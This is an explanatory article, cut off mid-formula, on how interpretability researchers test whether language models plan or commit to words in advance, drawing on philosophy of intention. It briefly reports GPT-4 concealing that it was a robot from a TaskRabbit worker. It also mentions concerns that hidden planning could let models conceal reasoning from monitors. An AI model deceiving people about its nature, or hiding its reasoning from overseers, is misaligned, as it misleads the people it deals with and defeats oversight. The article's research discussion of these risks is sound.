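# How to judge whether a language model plans or commits to its output in advance

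## How a language model writes and how its internal states are tested

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that continues text. The model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, the program adds one piece, and the process repeats with the longer text. This procedure doesn't require the model to settle early on how a sentence will end, but researchers have found traces inside some models of words that the models write only several steps later. It is still unclear whether these traces amount to planning, and whether a model that has them has committed itself to a particular word. Understanding the methods for answering these questions requires some knowledge of what happens between one word and the next.

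### One token at a time

A language model writes in *tokens*, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks, or the line break at the end of a line of verse. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and assigns every one a probability of coming next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". During training, developers run the model on enormous quantities of text and adjust its *weights*, millions or billions of internal numbers, so that the tokens that actually follow get higher probabilities. Further training turns the model into a chatbot. The weights don't change while the finished model writes.

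Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, neural networks built from a stack of *layers*. The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn adjusts these numbers. The list for a given token at a given layer is the model's *internal state* at that position. At the bottom of the stack, it mostly identifies the token. Higher up, it also reflects the token's context.

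*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes two fundamental components of these models. One processes information within a single position, and the other, *attention*, moves information between positions. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the state at "it" take in information from the state at "class". In models that generate text, attention lets a position draw on earlier positions but not later ones.

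An early state can therefore affect a later word in two ways. It can influence the next token, which becomes part of the text that all later tokens depend on. Later positions can also use the early state directly, through attention, even if nothing in the text reflects it. A hidden plan is possible only because of this second route. For example, the state at a line break could carry information about the last word of the coming line, and every position along the line could draw on it. Because no position can attend to later ones, the state at the line break doesn't change as the model continues, though later positions can vary in how much they use it.

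### Where chance enters

After the last layer, the model converts the internal state at the last position into a score for every token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The weights and the text so far fully determine the computation up to this point, so the same text produces the same probabilities each time, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers.

Chance comes in afterwards, when a separate and very simple procedure picks one token by a random draw from those probabilities. This is *sampling*, and the user or developer can adjust it. The usual control is the *temperature*, T. If s(w) is the model's score for token w, the probability of drawing w is

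p(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two words are in the running and that at a temperature of 1 "rabbit" has a probability of 60% and "habit" 40%. Halving the temperature makes it about 69 to 31. Doubling it makes it about 55 to 45. As the temperature approaches zero, the procedure picks "rabbit" every time. The network's scores are the same in all of these cases.

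If someone gives a model the same prompt a hundred times, and some of the answers end in "rabbit" and others in "habit", the model's internal state at the end of the prompt was the same in all hundred runs. The runs diverge when a different token is first drawn, and from then on the model is processing different text. So the different endings cannot reflect different choices the model had made before it started writing. Researchers who want to remove chance take the most likely token at every step, as Lindsey and colleagues did for what has since become the standard example.

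### The couplet

One prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Both lines rhyme and more or less make sense, but they don't show how each model produced them.

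Nainani and colleagues describe two possibilities. Under the *improvisation* hypothesis, the model writes each token to suit the text so far and looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. By the time Haiku has written "like a starving", the carrot, the hunger and the sound of "grab it" all make "rabbit" more likely, so the model need not have chosen it earlier. Under the *planning* hypothesis, the model picks "rabbit" in advance and then writes "like a starving" so that the line can end with that word.

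The *target* is the later word that a model is supposedly writing towards. The planning hypothesis consists of two claims about the target, which need separate evidence. *Forward planning* means that the model forms an early internal state that helps cause the target to appear later. *Backward planning* means that the model chooses the words before the target so that they lead up to it. A model could do one without the other. For example, it might hold "rabbit" in its internal state from the line break onwards, which helps it produce the word later, without this affecting the words in between.

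Developers train a language model to predict the next token, but that objective doesn't fully describe what the network learned to do in order to meet it. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that the model only predicts the next token because it was trained to do so. A good rhyme doesn't show that the model plans, either. *What's the plan?* (2026), a comparison of planning across many models, points out that much simpler poetry generators have managed rhyme and rhythm, which suggests that the task takes only limited planning. Since a model could produce the same finished line with or without planning, the evidence has to come from inside the model.

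### Probes, features, steering and patching

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's internal states. To build one for couplets, they could record the state at the line break in several thousand poems, label each state with the word that ended the next line, train the classifier on most of the examples and test it on the rest. If it does well on the poems it was not trained on, the state contains information about the coming word. But as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out, high accuracy does not mean that the model uses the information in its later computations. Rhymes make the result harder to interpret, because the state at the line break very likely carries the sound of "grab it", and a probe could learn that lines after "grab it" tend to end in "rabbit". It could then predict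 "rabbit" even if the model had not planned the word.

With a probe, researchers have to decide beforehand what to look for. *Features* are instead patterns found in the model's own activity. Because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, researchers don't start from single neurons but train a second network to break each internal state down into a few features from a very large dictionary. One common tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder*, which, as *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) explains, learns its dictionary without labelled examples. Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool with 30 million features. They look at the texts in which a feature is active and give it a name, such as "rabbit". If the "rabbit" feature is active at the line break, there is good reason to suspect that the model is already doing something with the word. This isn't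 proof, partly because the label is a human judgement and partly because the dictionary is an imperfect copy of the model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so failing to find a "rabbit" feature is weak evidence that there was no plan.

Probes and features show what a state contains. For a state to *represent* something, Millière and Buckner also require that the system use the information, which can be tested by changing the state and watching the output. *Steering* does this by adding a multiple of some pattern to the internal state while the model writes. A positive multiple strengthens the pattern, and a negative one suppresses it. If suppressing "rabbit" at the line break makes "rabbit" disappear from the end of the line, the pattern was helping to cause the word. Adding a pattern that was absent,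 such as "green", can show that the model will use such a state when it is present, but not how often the model forms one unaided. In both cases, the strength of the steering is a concern. In an experiment on opposites and synonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to apply a feature group at six times its natural strength to get the intended effect. Nainani and colleagues do not count a case as planning when steering merely reduces the output to nonsense, since a broken model will also fail to write the target.

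*Activation patching* replaces internal states in one run of a model with states from another. In the usual form, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), researchers save the states from one run, overwrite some of the states in a second run with them, and observe how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt, but with the state at one layer and one position taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that one state was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else. A similar test for the couplet would replace the state at the line break after "grab it" with the line-break state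 from a poem with a different rhyme. An advantage of patching is that the model really produced the inserted state. However, patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts, so it will not reveal a plan to end on an animal if both runs contain that plan.

### Written plans and hidden ones

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a plan can appear there in words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses an early case from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4 in 2023. The model had access to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelancers, and sent a worker a request to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. When prompted to write down its reasoning, the model produced "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and its reply to the worker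 followed that reasoning.

No probe is needed to find a plan that the model has written out, and later tokens can depend on that plan like any other text. But written reasoning may not match what the network is doing. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the one. Their analysis of its internal states showed that it had instead estimated the total roughly while separately calculating the last digit.

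The couplet leaves no room for written reasoning, because the token after the line break is already the first word of the new line. Any plan Haiku had for that line must therefore have been in its internal states. *What's the Plan?* uses the term *implicit planning* for cases like this, where the model selects the next token to prepare for a later one that it predicts. Implicit planning is harder to detect than planning in written reasoning, and it is the kind in dispute. It can also occur in models that write out their reasoning, since they produce that reasoning token by token too.

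### Why the answer matters

People say that chatbots assert things, answer questions and sometimes deceive, and on the usual accounts each of these requires an intention. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, said in an interview with the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that producing a sentence is not commonly thought to be enough for an assertion. On a traditional view, the speaker must also intend the hearer to come to believe something. The traditional definition of deception, which Thormann (2026) takes as a starting point, likewise requires the deceiver to cause a false belief intentionally. Whether language models have intentions is heavily disputed.

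According to Millière and Buckner, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that we are entitled to describe chatbots as answering questions because that is how we reliably and literally describe what they do, and that answering involves beliefs and intentions. On this view, we could attribute intentions to a chatbot without examining the model's internal workings. But *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) raises a doubt that everyday description does not remove. Philosophers in the tradition of Michael Bratman distinguish an intention from a mere objective partly by the commitment it involves, and it is not clear that anything in the way a chatbot produces text commits it to a specific outcome. Tests of how the model works are relevant to this doubt.

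There is also a practical reason to study this, even if the philosophical question is never settled. A monitor that reads only the output cannot detect a harmful step until the model takes it, while one that could read the choice from the internal states might stop the step beforehand. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong et al., 2025) suggests that findings about planning could help people understand and control what models generate. Nainani and colleagues warn that hidden planning could allow a model to pursue goals that nobody intended or to conceal its reasoning. Early warning is useful only to the extent that the model keeps to its choice. If the state at the line break points to "rabbit" but a third of the lines end in "habit", even a monitor that reads the state perfectly will be wrong a third of the time.

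## What philosophers mean by planning and commitment

Philosophers of action have studied what keeping to a choice involves for people, and much of the current debate draws on Michael Bratman of Stanford University. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he described people as planning creatures who often settle in advance what they will do. He developed the theory in his book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987).

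Bratman argued against the idea that an intention is just a combination of desires and beliefs. On this view, a woman who starts her car intentionally does so because she wants to get to work and believes that starting the car will help, and there is no further state of mind to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention gives a difficult case for this kind of theory. Someone intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book yet, so she has an intention even though she isn't doing anything that her desires and beliefs could explain.

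Bratman starts with intentions about the future because they show most clearly what intentions are for. People have limited time and attention, so they can't work out everything at the moment of acting. They also need their own later actions, and other people's, to fit together. Deciding some things in advance helps with both problems.

### What an intention adds to a desire

Suppose Ruth wants to visit her brother in another city on Saturday and also wants to go to a friend's party in her own city that evening. She knows she can't do both. In his 1987 book, Bratman calls desires potential influencers of conduct, while intentions are "conduct-controlling". Ruth's two desires may each influence what she does, but neither decides it. If she decides on Tuesday to visit her brother, she has an intention, and if nothing interferes, she will get on the train on Saturday without weighing the party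 against the visit again.

Ruth's decision settles what she will do that day. Bratman points out that people sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that they find equally attractive. Ruth might want to go to the party as much as she wants to see her brother, and still choose the visit. So an intention can't simply be whichever desire is strongest. A strong desire also doesn't settle the question by itself. If Ruth much prefers the visit, she will probably choose it, but the question remains open until she does.

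Once Ruth intends to go, she has to work out how. She needs a ticket and someone to feed the cat. Bratman treats this disposition to look for means as a sign of what a person intends. In his example, a runner intends to get to the track by 9 a.m. and to run a marathon, which he believes will wear down his sneakers. He will work out how to reach the track on time, but he won't look for ways to wear down his sneakers, because he expects the wear but doesn't intend it. Similarly, forecasting a line's last word isn't enough for backward planning.

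Ruth's intention also filters her other options. If her manager offers her a shift on Saturday, she will turn it down, even if she would like the money. Desires don't exclude one another in this way. Bratman says he could rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper today, even though he knows he can't do both. It would be irrational, though, for him to intend to do both.

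On Thursday, Ruth hears that the party will have live music. This makes the party slightly more attractive, but she doesn't reopen the question. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman defines stability as an intention's rational resistance to reconsideration. He emphasizes that people often rely on habit instead of deliberating about whether to reconsider, so it may never occur to Ruth to change her plans. For such cases, he proposes a limited principle under which the rationality of keeping a plan depends on the consequences of the general habit. If Ruth's habit generally serves her well, it was rational for her to keep her plan on Thursday, even if she would have enjoyed the party more. Bratman limits the principle to avoid a version of the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's objection in ethics that following a rule when breaking it would clearly be better is a kind of "rule-worship".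 Ruth should still reconsider if, for example, her brother falls ill.

Stability can rest on habit, so an agent doesn't have to keep asking itself whether to continue. A language model could therefore have a stable choice of "rabbit" without any internal state that represents the question of whether to keep it.

### Rational norms and causal tendencies

Some of these statements describe what intentions tend to cause, and others describe what a rational person ought to do. Ruth's decision makes it likely that she will buy a ticket. If she never gets round to it, she has made a mistake.

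Bratman makes the norm against incompatible intentions precise by distinguishing two kinds of consistency. A person's intentions are *weakly consistent* if they could all belong to one plan that doesn't contradict itself. They are *strongly consistent* if the person could also carry out the whole plan in a world where their beliefs are true. If Ruth intended both the visit and the party, her intentions would be weakly consistent, because the activities themselves are compatible, but not strongly consistent, because she believes that no train would get her home in time. He argues that intentions should be strongly consistent because people form intentions about the future largely to coordinate their activities, and they can't do this with a plan they believe to be impossible. He also uses this requirement, in a case about two linked video games, to argue that people can do something intentionally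 without strictly intending to do it.

Someone who breaks a norm of intention can still have the intention. Bratman imagines intending to stop at a bookstore while cycling home, although he knows he is absent-minded and may forget. He doesn't believe he will stop, but he still plans to. Bratman allows that he could even intend to stop while believing he won't, though this would normally be irrational. An intention therefore doesn't require confidence in the outcome. If a model has only a 60% chance of ending its line with "rabbit", that alone doesn't show that it lacks an intention to do so.

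In his interview with the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Iwan Williams said that people tend not to form inconsistent intentions precisely because doing so would be irrational. Philosophers sometimes call this a rational pressure. But experiments on a language model directly measure only what the model tends to do. Suppose researchers find "rabbit" and "habit" both active at the line break. They would get the same measurement whether or not the norms of intention apply to the model. If the norms apply, this might be a lapse, as if Ruth had accepted the party invitation after buying her ticket. If they don't, the model hasn't made a mistake, and the two states look more like desires than intentions.

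### When an agent may drop a goal

Computer scientists took up Bratman's theory to help them design artificial agents, and they wanted definitions that they could state in logic. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, defined commitment by specifying when an agent can drop its goals. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*. An agent x has a persistent goal that p, where p is some state of affairs, if:

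1. x has the goal that p will be true later;
2. x believes that p isn't true now; and
3. before x drops the goal, x comes to believe either that p is true or that p never will be.

In symbols, this is roughly

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, ALWAYS ¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)),

where BEL stands for belief and BEFORE(a, b) means that a becomes true before b does. The last part expresses the commitment, since an agent with an ordinary goal could drop it at any time. An intention to do something is then a persistent goal of having done it, with the extra requirement that the agent believed just beforehand that it was about to do it. This requirement excludes doing the action by accident.

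Cohen and Levesque used this definition to analyse the roles that Bratman had given to intentions. One role is to filter out conflicting intentions, so a cook who has only one egg and intends to boil it shouldn't also intend to make an omelette. Their theory also allows an agent to foresee a side effect without intending it. Someone who goes to the dentist expecting pain need not intend the pain.

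If visiting her brother is a persistent goal for Ruth, she must keep it as long as she believes she could visit him, even if they quarrel and she no longer wants to see him. Cohen and Levesque call this *fanatical* commitment. They also define a *relativized* version, in which the goal depends on a further condition and the agent may drop the goal if it comes to believe that the condition no longer holds. For example, Ruth's goal could depend on her being on good terms with her brother.

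Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, took a different approach. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) They treated intention as a basic attitude, on a par with beliefs and goals, and defined several strategies for keeping or dropping one. An agent with *blind* commitment keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved what it intended. With *single-minded* commitment, it also drops the intention if it no longer believes that success is possible. With *open-minded* commitment, it drops the intention on success or when it no longer has the corresponding goal. Ruth's trip shows how these strategies differ:

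| What changes before Saturday | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth comes to believe that there is no way to reach her brother's city | Keeps the intention | Drops it | Drops it |
| The trains are running, but visiting her brother is no longer a goal of hers | Keeps the intention | Keeps it | Drops it |

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, agents can have only goals they believe they could achieve, so an open-minded Ruth gives up the trip when she believes it is impossible.

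Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. This follows because they also take it as an axiom that an agent can't hold on to an intention forever, and a blindly committed agent can give one up only by believing it has succeeded. To prove that the agent really succeeds, they have to add the assumption that its beliefs are true.

An agent can also mix commitment strategies. For example, it might be open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It could then change its aim, but as long as it kept that aim, it wouldn't reconsider how to achieve it. For the couplet, this suggests asking separately whether a model keeps the aim of completing a rhyme and whether it keeps "rabbit" as the way to do so.

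These definitions also show why persistence alone is a poor measure of commitment. Suppose a model seems to have chosen "rabbit", but the random draw then produces several words after which "rabbit" makes no sense. A model that still wrote towards "rabbit" would resemble the blindly committed agent, while switching to "habit" would be compatible with single-minded commitment. A switch would count against stability if "rabbit" still fitted just as well and nothing else relevant had changed.

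*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a way to measure commitment along these lines. An agent counts as committed to a goal if its score, called the intention quotient, stays high from some point onwards and falls significantly only when the agent believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is no longer feasible. For a language model, a comparable score might be the probability that the line will end in "rabbit", re-estimated after each word. This would measure persistence, but it wouldn't show that the model had chosen the word, because the obvious ending to a line would get a high score too.

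### Williams's five marks of intention

Williams applied this tradition to language models in the preprint *Intention-like Representations in Language Models?*. The following account comes from his interview with the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. He chose five properties that philosophers commonly associate with intentions and compared them with what researchers had found inside the models. He did not claim that the five make up an agreed definition.

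The first is *directive function*. A belief should fit the world, while an intention should lead the agent to change the world to fit the intention. If there is no beer in the fridge, someone who believes there is should give up the belief, while someone who intends to put some there should do so.

Intentions also vary in their *distance in time* from the action, which Williams calls distality. Someone can intend to click her fingers now or to retire in her sixties. Intentions vary in *abstraction* as well. A dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, while someone who intends to get a well-paying job leaves nearly everything open. Bratman gives the related example of a good basketball player who intends to take a jump shot and knows that this involves stopping on his left foot, but need not separately intend to stop on that foot. Similarly, a model's internal state might specify the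 word "rabbit", or only that the line should end with something that rhymes with "grab it".

Williams uses *commitment* to cover both settling and stability. *Planning* concerns how an intention affects later reasoning. A person who intends to go on holiday next summer has to choose a destination and buy tickets, and she should avoid forming intentions that conflict with the trip. Williams calls the search for means a vertical constraint and the need to fit with other intentions a horizontal one.

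Williams doubts there is a clear yes-or-no answer to whether language models have intentions, because a state can have some of these properties and lack others. His result is mixed, and he finds the models weakest on commitment.

### Why directive function is contested

Besides the features from the couplet study, Williams considered *function vectors*, internal patterns that Eric Todd and colleagues found to play an important role in carrying out particular tasks. A model given the words "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up" can infer the pattern and continue with "down". Todd and colleagues extracted a function vector for producing opposites and inserted it while a model was processing the single word "common", and the model produced "rare".

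Whether such a pattern has a directive function depends on what "function" means. In a minimal sense, a part's function is the causal role it plays in the behaviour of the whole. The vector for opposites appears to have a directive function in this sense, because inserting it makes the model produce opposites.

Some philosophers require a *proper function*, which depends on how the part came to exist. A heart causes blood to circulate, but it is also supposed to do so, because pumping blood helped the ancestors of today's animals survive. The equivalent history for a part of a language model is its training. A model that learns to predict the next token trains on text people have already written, so a state for "rabbit" could become established because it helps the model anticipate how lines after "grab it" end. The state would then be more like a forecast than a plan, and its ability to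 steer the model's own writing would be a side effect. Other training methods reward the model for good text it writes itself, so a state might become established because it brings about good endings. Williams therefore suggests that some language models may have states with directive proper functions, while others have only states that play a directive causal role.

A part might also get its function from the purposes of the people who use the whole system, even if they don't know about the part. Certain minerals make ancient Roman concrete unusually durable in seawater, and it seems reasonable to say their function is to strengthen the concrete, although the Romans knew nothing about them. On this view, a "rabbit" feature could have the function of helping to complete rhymes because people use the model to write poems.

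Timing is a further complication, because a model processes the whole prompt before it begins to write. Williams notes that a function vector or feature in the middle of a long prompt isn't yet producing any output. It may only describe the text at that stage, but the same pattern could have a directive role later, once the model is writing. This complication doesn't arise at the couplet's line break, because the model starts writing immediately afterwards.

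Steering and patching can establish a state's causal role, but establishing its proper function would require evidence about training. Readers should therefore take the statement that a feature "makes" a model write "rabbit" as a claim about cause and effect, which could be true whether or not training selected the feature for that purpose.

### Planning without commitment

In people, planning and commitment tend to go together. Williams points out that a person usually has to commit to one thing or another before she can work out the details. Still, each can occur without the other. Before making up her mind, Ruth could look up the trains, find someone to feed the cat and choose something to wear to the party. She would be working out the means to two incompatible ends without having settled on either. Richard Holton has argued that people can have partial intentions, which lead them to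 pursue one route to an end while keeping others open. Ruth could also commit without planning, if she decided firmly on a trip that needs no preparation and did nothing about it until Saturday.

A language model could also plan without committing. States for "rabbit" and "habit" might both shape the words along the line so that it suits either ending, and the random draw would then decide between them at the last word. These states would help cause the ending, but the model wouldn't have settled on an ending in advance. Conversely, a model might settle on "rabbit" at the line break and keep to it without any backward planning.

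Settling and stability can also occur without each other. If Ruth decided on the visit on Tuesday, the party on Wednesday and the visit again on Thursday, she would have settled the question three times, but her choices wouldn't be stable. Conversely, a model might give "rabbit" a 60% chance and "habit" a 40% chance throughout the line. The probabilities would be stable, but the model wouldn't have settled on either word.

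### Whether an intention is an internal state

The discussion so far has assumed that an intention is a state of an agent, which researchers might look for inside a model. *Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects this view, which it describes as by far the most common among philosophers. It argues that acting with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or failing in a particular way to do it, and that the two cases share no state of intention. If this is correct, no feature at the line break could be an intention, whatever its effects.

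Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that techniques for matching internal states with beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile to give researchers the results they need, and that interpretation should be based on behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both what language models represent internally and how they are disposed to act.

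Researchers can make progress without resolving this dispute. Before deciding whether to call a state an intention, they can ask how it affects the text the model writes and whether one candidate word excludes the others.

### A checklist for the tests

The accounts of Bratman, Cohen and Levesque, Rao and Georgeff, and Williams suggest five separate conditions. A model could meet any of them in one kind of task but not in another.

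| Condition | Evidence that a model meets it | Evidence that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Early presence | Before the model writes the target, an internal state identifies it better than simple cues such as the rhyme would allow | Predictions of the target are no better than those from simple cues |
| Causing the target | Strengthening, suppressing or replacing the state changes how often the model writes the target | The target appears just as often, or the output turns to nonsense |
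| Shaping the means | Changing the state also changes the words in between, so that they suit the new target | Only the target changes |
| Settling among rivals | The model selects one candidate, and incompatible candidates no longer compete with it | Several candidates remain in competition until the model writes one |
| Stability | The choice survives minor changes to the text, and gives way when the target no longer fits | The choice changes without a relevant change in the text |

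Forward planning requires both early presence and causing the target, and the test of backward planning is shaping the means. Commitment consists of settling and stability. The condition on causing the target uses "function" only in the causal sense, because that is what interventions can measure.

The list omits Williams's distance in time and abstraction because they describe a plan without determining whether there is one. It is still worth recording how many tokens before the target the state appears, and whether it specifies a word, a rhyme or only a general topic. A state that appears one token before "rabbit" would technically be early, but it would appear too late to shape the rest of the line.

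The conditions also require different amounts of evidence. Researchers can test for early presence, causing the target and shaping the means by studying one candidate word at a time. Testing for settling also requires studying rival candidates, and testing for stability requires following the choice from when the model makes it until it writes the target.

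## Testing whether the coming words can be read from the model early

The first condition on the checklist is early presence. Before the model writes the target, some internal state must identify it better than simple cues would allow. Researchers usually test this with a probe. Probing is the weakest of the tests because they observe the model without changing anything inside it. But it takes fairly little compute, and they can apply it to almost any property of a text, such as how long an answer will be or which animal will appear in a story.

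### How to run the test

Suppose researchers want to test whether a model has chosen the animal in a story before it writes the first word. They give the model several thousand prompts that ask for a story about an animal, save its internal state at the end of each prompt, and label each state with the animal that later appeared.

Next, researchers divide the prompts into three groups. They train probes on the first group and use the second to choose the best one, for example by comparing layers. They use the third group only once, to measure the chosen probe's accuracy. If they picked the best of a hundred probes by its score on the third group, that score would be too high, because the probe would have come first partly by luck. Testing the probe on prompts from a different source is a stricter check, because quirks of wording are less likely to help it there.

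A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 40% of the stories are about a fox, a probe can be right 40% of the time by always answering "fox". A stricter baseline is a second classifier that sees only the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) builds one from features like the prompt's length, domain and keywords. It treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that the probe clearly beats this baseline, and notes that most probing work omits this comparison.

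Even with this baseline, a probe can't show that the state contains information missing from the prompt, because the model computes the state at the end of the prompt from the prompt alone. If the model always writes the most likely token, anyone with a copy of it could predict the whole answer from the prompt. A probe can show that the model has already put the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. How informative this is depends on how hard it would have been to get the same information from the text.

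*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The paper tests whether a model's internal states 48 tokens into its reasoning, before it has given an answer, can predict whether that answer will be correct. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Surface features of the text scored 0.515, and adding the internal states raised this by 0.243. A classifier that used the words of the prompt and of the same 48 tokens scored 0.641, which was 0.118 below the internal states. But a fine-tuned language model predicted correctness from the text better than that classifier did, and the paper concludes that the internal states don't outperform every text-based predictor across questions.

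Sampling also limits how accurate a probe can be. The state at the end of the prompt is the same in every run, so if the model writes "rabbit" in 60 of 100 runs and "habit" in 40, a probe reading that state can't be right more than 60 times.

### Predicting properties of a whole response

The most ambitious use of this test is the study of response planning by Dong et al. They trained probes, which were small neural networks, on the states of eight models to predict six attributes of a response before the model had written any of it. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and each had about 7 or 8 billion weights. Four had been trained further to follow instructions, and the other four were the corresponding base models. The last column of the table gives examples of clues that a prompt might contain.

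| Attribute | What the probe predicts | Possible clue in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | The number of tokens | Whether the question calls for an essay or a single fact |
| Reasoning steps | The number of steps in the solution to a maths problem | How many quantities the problem mentions |
| Character choice | Which of four animals appears in a story | The setting of the story |
| Multiple-choice answer | Which of five options the model picks after explaining its reasoning | The question itself, if the model usually answers correctly |
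| Answer confidence | Whether the model's answer is correct | How difficult the question is |
| Factual consistency | Whether the model's verdict on a statement matches the truth | How obscure the statement is |

Dong et al. scored the probe's predictions of length and reasoning steps by how well their rank order matched that of the real values, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For the instruction-following version of Qwen2-7B, the probe scored 0.85 on length and 0.82 on reasoning steps. When they trained the probe on one set of prompts and tested it on another, the scores fell to 0.64 and 0.66. The probe for the base version scored much lower on length, with 0.57 on the original prompts and 0.30 on new ones, but about the same on reasoning steps. Probes for both types of model beat random guessing on the other four attributes.

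The test on new prompts makes it unlikely that the probes had just memorised quirks of one dataset. However, random guessing is a weak baseline, and many of the clues in the table would carry over to new prompts. For example, a problem with more quantities tends to need more steps, whichever dataset it comes from. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much of the probes' accuracy came from the model's own processing.

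Dong et al. did guard against a different shortcut. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions in English or French, depending on the language of the prompt. A probe could distinguish "yes" or "no" from "oui" or "non" by detecting the language of the next token, which wouldn't show that the model had anticipated its answer. They therefore require the attribute to be independent of the next token. In the multiple-choice task, they told the models to give an analysis before the answer, which prevents the first word from revealing the choice, but a probe can still use information in the question.

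They also asked the models to estimate attributes of their own responses, such as length, and found that the probes estimated these far more accurately. They think the models' internal states contain more information about the plan than the models can report. They may be right, but the comparison is uneven because each probe was trained on many examples of how long its model's answers turn out to be, while the model had at most a few examples in its prompt.

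The claim that these results show planning rests largely on how Dong et al. define it. They say that a model exhibits response planning if a probe can predict attributes of its response with non-trivial accuracy, and their results meet that definition. But of the conditions in the checklist, they tested only early presence, and they did not make the comparison to the prompt that this condition requires. They acknowledge that their work leaves open whether the states influence what the model writes. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow instructions about length, makes a similar inference. It takes a high correlation between the state at the first generated token and the final length to suggest that the model has implicitly decided how much to write. But a probe could get the same correlation by recovering the length requested in the prompt, such as 200 words.

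### Predicting exact words

Earlier work had tried to read individual tokens. Pal, Sun and colleagues (*Future Lens*, 2023) asked how much a single internal state reveals about the tokens after the next one. For example, given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model GPT-J-6B continues with "New York". The state at "in" has to help produce "New", and the question is whether it also contains information about "York".

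Besides training simple probes, they moved the state into a run of the model on an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model then produced the original continuation. Their best method used a prompt optimised to bring out the information. At some layers it predicted later tokens with over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that guessed each token from the one before it.

This result is less striking because Pal and colleagues tested only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly, and text at such places is probably more predictable than usual. The baseline also used just one token, while the state could reflect hundreds. Someone who reads "Madison Square Garden is located in New" can guess "York" without access to the model. Accuracy rose from 26% where the model's confidence in its next token was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%.

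In less predictable text, information about exact words seems to fade quickly. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a different study from *What's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on ordinary text in three models as a control for its work on rhyme. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. This doesn't rule out information that a linear probe can't use. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used more flexible probes, but its results about long-range structure were inconclusive.

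Coarser information about the coming text can be read further ahead. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used probes to predict what types of event would come next in a story, such as a social event or a change in the state of the world. In all four models, the probes beat a baseline based only on how common each type was, at least four events ahead. At the longest distances, only 5 to 12 stories remained per model, so those results are shaky. The baseline also didn't use the story so far, which would help any reader guess what comes next.

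### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two explanations for why a model trained to predict the next token might produce a state that contains information about later text. With *pre-caching*, the model computes something now because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. With *breadcrumbs*, the information that helps with the next token happens to help with later ones too. At the couplet's line break, a model that pre-caches might work out "rabbit" even though this doesn't help it choose "His". With breadcrumbs, the model might represent a hungry animal because that helps it choose "His", and the same information might then make "rabbit" easier to produce at the end.

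A probe can't distinguish these cases because the information is present in both. Wu and colleagues separated them by changing how the model learns. In ordinary training, when a model predicts a token badly, the training procedure adjusts every computation that contributed to the error, including those at earlier positions whose states the later position used through attention. Ordinary training therefore rewards earlier computations for being useful later.

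To write this down, let ℓⱼ be the error at position j, and let θᵢ be the weights as the model uses them at position i. (The weights are really the same everywhere, but separate labels make it possible to track where each adjustment comes from.) The training signal is

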